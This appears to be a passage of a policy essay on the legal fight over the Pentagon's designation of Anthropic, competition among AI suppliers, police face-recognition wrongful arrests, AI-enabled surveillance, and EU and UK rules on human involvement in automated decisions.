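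The California record makes both incidents look weaker as evidence. One of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

The majority had a better answer to Anthropic's argument that it has no remote "kill switch". A delivered model doesn't change, but the Pentagon needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas wrote that the military could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Control over training gives a supplier lasting power that a contract can't easily remove. But every company that trains such models has this power, and the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. Those tests could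 catch a plain refusal to do a task, though perhaps not a subtler change.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", limit it to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Henderson had said at the May hearing that she could see no evidence of malice. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

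The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law and differed mainly on why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while the majority saw a response to a rejected contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view because it tied the designation directly to that term. But the government also told agencies with no military role to stop using Claude and announced that contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic, which supports Lin's view because a dispute over one clause doesn't explain such broad measures.

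On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore Claude to the military, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

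### Who should set the limits

The government's case begins with the democratic principle that if a use is lawful, the people answerable for national defence should decide whether it is wise. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected Amodei. Trump and Hegseth put it more strongly, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's values being bad. If the government accepted one supplier's admirable conditions, it would find it harder to reject another's, perhaps from an owner who opposed helping a particular ally.

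Military systems combine products from many suppliers, and commanders can't plan well if each supplier has its own list of forbidden uses. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, a company executive could have delayed an urgent operation. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

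Anthropic's case begins with its freedom not to sell. It set its limits in advance, and the Pentagon worked under them for about a year without treating them as a security risk. Amodei also agreed that operational decisions belong to the military. He said the company was excluding broad categories of use and did not want a say in particular missions.

Anthropic also has an answer to the claim that legality should be enough. Legislators wrote surveillance law when it took many analysts to combine scattered records into a picture of someone's life. AI can do this cheaply for millions of people, and the records can include data the government has bought. Until the law changes, "any lawful use" permits uses that legislators may never have considered. Government lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, so the people affected may have no chance to object.

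Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it a further claim to be heard on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer may know about failures that its customer has not yet seen, and warning that its product is unsafe for a certain purpose isn't taking over military command. The Pentagon could reply that it does its own testing and must weigh the risk of using a weapon against the risk of lacking one. The most useful arrangement would probably require the Pentagon to consider the supplier's evidence before deploying such a weapon, and to explain any decision to go ahead despite it.

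The arguments are compatible up to a point, since the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude with restrictions and Anthropic can refuse to sell it without them. The Pentagon also has a reason to do more than end its own contract, because contractors might build Claude into products for the military. That justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, but not stopping a contractor from using Claude for an unrelated customer, as Hegseth's announcement purported to do.

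Under democratic control, elected officials make the decisions, but legislators and courts must also know what those officials are doing and be able to stop them. A supplier is a poor substitute for this oversight because it can change its policy, may not see how its product is used, and protects only the people it chooses. But while the law has gaps, a supplier's refusal to allow a use may be one of the few things preventing it.

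### When a rival can take the contract

A refusal protects people only if the customer can't easily go elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement was ready within hours, and Axios reported that other model-makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Suppose that four companies could supply the Pentagon, that it needs only one of them, and that each has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is

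0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So each company would probably refuse, but the limit would still fail more often than not. The figures are invented, and real companies don't decide independently. Once one accepts, the others know that refusing will cost them money and may protect nobody. Each can then reason that it would do more good by taking the contract and negotiating modest safeguards. That might be true for a single company, but if they all reason this way, the customer can get almost any terms it wants.

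The designation raised the cost of refusing well beyond the lost $200 million agreement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the case, describing the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". But other suppliers could see what had happened to Anthropic, and Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement applies to all of them, including any that share Anthropic's concerns.

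However, OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. OpenAI also strengthened its wording on surveillance after public criticism, which suggests that a company can sometimes restore part of a limit after signing.

A supplier also has more bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and news reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun using Mythos. This bargaining power may help the company with the best model keep its limits for a while, but it does little for a company whose model is easy to replace. A law banning the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance would be more dependable, because no supplier could then win the contract by agreeing to it.

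## Mass surveillance and police face recognition

American police forces that use face recognition to find suspects usually have a rule that a match is only a lead, which an officer must verify before making an arrest. The rule should protect people who merely look like a suspect, but it doesn't protect people the software identifies correctly and the government has no good reason to watch. Surveillance of these people was the main worry behind Anthropic's surveillance exception.

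### How a face search works

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in his case, explains how police face recognition works. Police start with a probe image, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers representing its features. It compares this template with those of stored photos, such as mugshots and driver's licence pictures, and gives each pair a similarity score. Photos that score above a chosen threshold go on a candidate list, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

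A face recognition score of 93% measures how similar the templates made from two photos are, not the probability that the photos show the same person. If the offender's photo isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, however high the scores.

The expected number of false candidates in one search is

database size × false-match rate

where the false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that still score above the threshold. Suppose the rate is one in a million. A database of 500,000 photos would then produce

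500,000 × 0.000001 = 0.5

false candidates per search, or one in every two searches. FACES, a Florida database that at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use in 2022, held more than 38.5 million images. At the same rate, it would produce

38,500,000 × 0.000001 = 38.5

The rate is hypothetical, and real rates vary with the software, the threshold and the quality of the image. The software is equally accurate in both examples, but the larger database returns 77 times as many innocent lookalikes.

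A larger database is also more likely to contain the offender, so police have good reason to want one. But there is only one offender, so at best about one candidate in 40 would be the right person in the FACES example. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but might also remove the offender, whose face may score poorly if the still is blurry. A larger database makes the human check harder, because the closest lookalike among 38.5 million photos will probably resemble the offender more than the closest among 500,000.

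Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, cite studies that found face recognition has higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, younger people and the elderly. They add that most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested because of the technology are Black.

### What counts as verification

The Jacksonville Beach police, who sought Dillon's arrest, had a written policy that called face-search results "strictly investigative leads" and required the department to make its own identification. According to the complaint, the policy didn't specify what other evidence an officer needed. An officer could look at the two photos, decide they showed the same man, and believe this verified the match. The complaint also says even professional face examiners have made errors in about 30% of simulated tasks.

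Showing the candidate's photo to a witness is a weaker check than it appears, because the witness may only repeat the software's mistake. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the offender, and police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble the candidate. Those people will usually look less like the offender than the candidate does, so a witness may pick him even if he is innocent.

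Suppose an examiner and a witness each accept an innocent lookalike 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept him in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If the same resemblance fools them both, the figure could be as high as 30%, in which case the second check would add no protection.

According to the complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States followed a false match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photos. These cases can't show what share of false matches police catch, because nobody publishes the number that officers rejected. The true number of wrongful arrests could be higher. Fortune (2024) quotes a warning that people charged after a face search and a lineup often face significant pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record.

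### How the checks failed in Detroit, Fargo and New York

The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes the first such arrest to become public. In 2018 someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit officers put this photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same poor video.

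A detective then applied for a warrant but left out information that would have shown the magistrate how weak both identifications were. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The contractor could not provide an independent check because both identifications relied on the same evidence, and the magistrate could not provide one without the missing information.

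The software may not have made a mistake in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. In spring 2025, a woman with a fake ID stole from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on a fake ID through their own software, which pointed to Lipps. They shared the result with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the surveillance photos through it.

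Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged that the photo on a fake ID need not show the person who uses it. If the thief used a picture of Lipps, the match was correct, and the error was treating it as evidence of who the woman in the bank was. Comparing Lipps with the surveillance footage might have exposed the error. Her lawsuit says that she differed from that woman in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

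West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but Fargo's detectives sent their case to the prosecutor. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the prosecutor issued charges on 1 July, and a judge then approved a warrant and extradition. Lipps was arrested on 14 July. Zibolski defended these steps as "the criminal justice system at work". But each official reviewed a case the detective had put together, and it seems none of them found out where Lipps had been on the days of the thefts.

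Lipps spent 108 days in custody in Tennessee, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, and almost eight weeks in jail in Fargo. The Fargo police say they learned only on 5 December that she was in custody. A detective interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and she went free just before Christmas, having lost her home and her car.

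In March 2026 Zibolski admitted mistakes and temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition. Lipps is suing the city for $10 million. On 2 December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

In one New York case, the first check on face recognition worked, but the police bypassed it. In February 2025, a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the police department's inspector general, says the official face-search unit found no match for the man in the surveillance video. Within hours, the detective got a possible match from another unit, in the Intelligence Division. The Legal Aid Society doesn't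 know how that unit found the match, but suspects that it sometimes searches photos from outside the department's own collection, which the department's rules forbid without special approval.

According to ZME Science, the software returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and an examiner chose Trevis Williams. The examiner warned in the report that the match was "not probable cause to arrest", but the victim picked him from a lineup and the police arrested him without checking his alibi. The victim had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. His phone had been about 12 miles away, according to a 2025 New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. A face template contains no information about height or location, so a human check should have added this sort of evidence.

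Sometimes the person checking an identification doesn't know that it came from a face search. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. As with the old military label on the school in Minab, people later in the process had little reason to question the identification because they couldn't see where it came from.

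### What a judge will accept

A warrant should add an independent check, but a judge usually knows only what the officer puts in the application. Dillon's complaint alleges that the officer left out a licence-plate records search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area. Officers can face consequences for such omissions. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been arrested for cheque fraud. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

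He also declined at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts. Osorio's case is not on the list of 14 wrongful arrests that Yu and Wessler published earlier in the year, which suggests that such counts are incomplete.

In August 2025 a different judge had ruled for a Detroit officer who arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup after a face search. The rulings are compatible if a lineup counts as corroboration. But if it does, a ban on arrests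 based on an uncorroborated match would probably not have protected Robert Williams or Trevis Williams, because a witness had picked each of them.

### Detroit after the 2024 settlement

Detroit addressed this weakness when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a lineup. Before holding a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The ACLU of Michigan says the settlement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017, and that a court can enforce it for four years.

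The local news site BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police ran 28 face searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the new rules, which took effect in August 2024. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests all predate the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since known cases were rare before the settlement too. Most of the benefit may have come from running fewer searches rather than from checking each match better.

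It is unknown whether the restrictions left more crimes unsolved. In 2020 about 60% of 115 requests produced a possible match, while in 2025 only one of nine searches produced a lead. A possible match doesn't mean the crime was solved, though. The department has spent almost $2.4 million on the technology but has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction.

The police still have a reasonable case for using face recognition. Michigan's state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. A face search could provide the only lead in a murder case, and a false lead does little harm to an innocent person if an officer rules them out before an arrest. Witnesses also pick the wrong person in cases that involve no software. To judge whether face recognition does more good than harm,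 a city would have to record the crimes the software helped solve and the innocent people it drew into investigations.

### Face scans by immigration agents

Detroit's policy bans officers from using face recognition for surveillance on mobile devices and at protests. Federal immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan the faces of people they meet and search several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app's use during a Minnesota campaign that sent thousands of agents into Minneapolis and other communities. The city estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, though this doesn't show how many began with a scan.

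Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for using border face recognition on the streets. The change affects accuracy because a border check can compare a passenger with a short list. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, searching the 300 people booked on a flight would produce an average of 0.0003 false candidates, while searching a database the size of FACES would produce 38.5.

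Unlike detectives working from a blurry still, agents on the street can take a clear photo and ask the person for documents. But they may decide within minutes whether to detain someone, before a prosecutor or judge has seen the case. A requirement to confirm the match would therefore protect people only if agents had to take contrary evidence seriously, such as a passport that doesn't match the app's result.

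The number of people who make such decisions could grow considerably. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status by face. Even if the app's error rate stayed the same, more scans would mean more false matches, and the officers who act on them would be harder to supervise.

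Recent lawsuits challenge the government's handling of information about people who watch its agents. In July 2026 three observers of immigration enforcement sued the Department of Homeland Security, alleging that it illegally recorded them and revoked their membership of programmes that speed up border checks for approved travellers (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a claim that the department broke federal privacy law by secretly collecting personal data on people who documented ICE operations.

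Court records from Maine help explain how such data can affect people later. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) describes how information ICE holds about a person can reach the officials who screen travellers at the border. If the observers' allegations are true, they were harmed because the department knew who they were.

### When the labour of watching disappears

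The labour of surveillance long limited how many people a government could watch. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that AI removes this limit. The US government can buy personal data from companies and, with few exceptions, lawfully analyse it in bulk. The main exception that courts can enforce covers certain phone location data, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has still bought location data without a warrant.

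Staff could never read every message in a large database, and people could evade a search for a dissident's name by not writing it. A language model can work out from context whom a message is about. The guest post warns that a model could combine such clues to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

A rough calculation shows how much cheaper this could be. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to read a message and earns $30 an hour. To read a million messages would take about 2,778 hours and cost

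2,778 × $30 ≈ $83,000

Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. If each message, with the instructions and the model's answer, took 200 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the total would be

200 × $1 = $200

These are assumptions, and prices differ widely between models. But even at $20 per million tokens, the model would cost $4,000, less than 5% of what the human readers would cost.

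The government could also afford to have a person review the messages the model flagged. If the model flagged 1% of all messages, or 10,000, reviewing each for a minute would take about 167 hours and cost $5,000. The reviewer might clear someone whose joke the model had wrongly flagged, but would not protect someone who really had criticised the government.

### Warrants, laws, audits and refusals by staff

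Warrants are the most established protection. Investigators need a court's approval to tap an American's phone, and intelligence agencies need approval from a special court for foreign intelligence surveillance. But the law does not always require a warrant. According to the guest post, an agency may not deliberately seek mass data on Americans, but it may keep what it picks up while pursuing foreigners and later search that data for a particular citizen. It generally needs no warrant for data it buys. Requiring a warrant to search both kinds of data would close much of this gap, provided judges also learned how the agency had chosen its target.

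Legislatures can ban a practice outright, even one that officials consider vital, but it may take years. In 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. That programme had begun without warrants under President George W. Bush. Legislators also have to know about a practice before they can ban it. A director of national intelligence once denied under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. According to the guest post, the government used "collecting" to mean searching its databases, and used another word for adding data to them.

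Local bans have a different weakness, because agencies they don't cover can still use face recognition. At least 20 American jurisdictions, including Minneapolis, have banned police use of the technology, but the Minneapolis ban didn't stop federal agents from using Mobile Fortify during their campaign there. In New York, a fire marshal ran a wider face search for a police detective than the police department's own rules allowed, as the judge in the case recognised. A ban is therefore more effective if it also covers the use of results from other agencies, and if it applies across a whole country or, like the European Union's limits on biometric identification, several countries.

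Audits can uncover this kind of evasion if investigators have full records and publish what they find. Detroit has completed the audit that its settlement required, but its police could not immediately give the news site BridgeDetroit a summary. The state police asked the site for $1,000 to produce records of how often they had run face searches for Detroit. Even a thorough, public audit normally checks whether officials followed the rules, so it may find nothing wrong if the law permits an agency to buy messages and search them for critics.

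Staff can object even when the law permits a programme. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the Bush administration's surveillance, some without knowing what it involved. Their objections caused an internal scandal, but the government later continued the programme on a new legal basis.

AI may weaken this protection further, because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation the government needs. On the earlier assumptions, about 17 full-time analysts would need a month to read a million messages, and any of them could refuse or alert a legislator. A few people could run a model that did the same work. The supplier could train the model to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit has accepted that the government may treat a supplier's power to do so as a security risk.

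## Privacy and the European rule that a human must decide

European Union law gives people special rights when a machine alone decides whether they get a loan or keep their job. Most of those rights don't apply if an employee makes the decision with the machine's help. Courts have therefore had to decide how much a person must contribute for a decision to count as human. Their rulings protect people against some careless and unexplained decisions, but offer less protection against the collection and analysis of personal data before a decision is made.

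### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may still let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

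The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an incentive to add nominal human involvement. A bank whose software refuses applicants by itself needs an exception and must offer safeguards, but if the bank has a clerk approve each refusal, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, describes how European regulators have tried to prevent this. Their guidance says that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Other GDPR rules, such as the duty to keep data accurate, apply whether a person or a machine decides.

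### A credit score that counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ because of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

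The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, so the main question was whether a score could be a "decision" when a bank later acted on it. The court held that it could if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

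The ruling closed a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have done so because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so this kind of scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

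It remains unclear how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60% after examining their income and savings, the ruling clearly covers scores sent to the first bank but perhaps not to the second. Even if the first bank checked every application carefully, the applicant would still need to know what the score was based on, because the score largely determined the result.

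### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software had taken only the first step, and that two members of its risk team had reviewed the software's findings, considered other facts and made the final decision, as its protocols required.

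For three of the drivers, the court found that the staff's review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the staff worked remotely in Kraków, that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, and that the drivers had no chance to be heard. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and found that Uber had breached Article 22. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

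The court expected Uber to provide evidence of the review, which helps drivers because they can't see what happens inside the company. But evidence that a review took place doesn't show that it could have caught a mistake, since an interviewer could listen to the driver and still follow the software. Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful, as a lower court had accepted, and stressed that the case concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

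Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. The court considered a complete refusal disproportionate, according to a summary by a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). But the drivers then had to go back to court to enforce the ruling. A drivers' union reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a district court found in October 2023 that Uber had not followed the order in two drivers' cases.

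Metikoš criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver dismissed by a manager who genuinely considered the software's advice could then have less right to learn how the software works than a driver dismissed by the software alone. Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020 and granted a request about a partly automated decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, narrows this gap with a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make using many high-risk systems.

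According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues in a newer claim that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and assigning rides automatically, with no human review. If the claim succeeds, hiring people to approve each fare would hardly solve the problem, because they would have to approve so many that their review would probably be symbolic too.

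### When the affected person checks the machine

An explanation lets the person affected by a decision check it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU judgment, the information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer showed a very good credit standing. A Vienna court concluded that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

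The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that a customer subject to an automated credit assessment has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company considers any of this information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

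For example, a company could tell a rejected customer that it would have accepted them without an unpaid bill from 2021. The customer might know at once that the bill belonged to someone with the same name, which a reviewer at the company might never discover. In most of the experiments on explanations, by contrast, reviewers judged other people's cases. The customer knows more of the relevant facts than such reviewers and has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

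This check begins only after the refusal, though, and only if the customer has the time and confidence to pursue it. It also doesn't restore privacy, since the customer may find that every fact in the file is correct and still object to the company having it.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the package is meant to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

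The conditions resemble today's exceptions, but the Commission also wanted to let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. At present, a lender with enough staff to assess applications may struggle to show that automation is "necessary". The change would remove this uncertainty for companies but make it harder for applicants to insist that a person assess them from the start.

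EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

The United Kingdom has already gone further. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The new text of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) treats a significant decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This test resembles the Amsterdam court's approach, but its consequences are weaker. British organisations may generally let machines make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions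 apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The British approach relies on people to ask for the human check. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them ask for a review, and the reviewers correct every mistake they see. 950 people would still be wrongly refused. So d, the share of errors that people catch, can't exceed the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review, however careful the reviewers are. A company could still save money and make decisions faster, and applicants would benefit if the machine made far fewer mistakes than the company's staff had.

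### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits. This oversight should "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", according to a passage quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Lavender.

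Under the law, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, although a warning did not stop participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from discriminating.

The duties fall on organisations, not on the individual overseer. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to put in place. That organisation must then assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties do more to ensure that overseers have power and knowledge than that they have the right intentions. For example, a bank can appoint a trained overseer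 who has full authority to reverse a loan refusal but whose bonus depends on limiting bad loans.

Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by comparing their face with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where people can lose their freedom because of a false match.

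The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses review by a second person in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The second reviewer can either look at the first reviewer's decision or assess the case without knowing it. Withholding the first decision prevents the first reviewer from influencing the second. But both can still make the same mistake if they compare the same two photos, as can happen in police face searches.

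Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Changes made in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, people who object to a credit or hiring decision must rely mainly on the GDPR and other existing law.

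### Green's objection and the replies

After examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the technology policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like these can make matters worse. In a passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, he objects that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", so the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". The promise of a reviewer reassures the public and lets the agency avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all.

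Suppose an agency's staff wrongly refuse 5% of benefit claims, and a proposed algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. The agency probably couldn't get approval to let the algorithm decide alone, but it might if it promised that an official would review every case. If the officials catch a fifth of the errors, the share of wrongly refused claims is

10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%

In that case, the oversight rule reduces the algorithm's errors but still leaves claimants worse off than before, because the agency would not have introduced the algorithm without the rule. The argument fails if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, since even a weak reviewer is better than none.

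Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. People might still review individual cases, but their presence would no longer be enough to justify the system.

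Kandikatla and Radeljić share some of these doubts but would keep human oversight and match it to the risk. A person would approve decisions that could do serious harm and only monitor the less dangerous ones. This would save reviewers' time for the most dangerous cases, but it doesn't answer Green's main objection, because reviewers can fail in those cases too.

The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis. In guidance that does not interpret the law, it warns against the common mistake of believing that human oversight can make up for a system's defects. One example is a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help they got. Employment advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS also reports that many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme,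 which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets put volume above accuracy.

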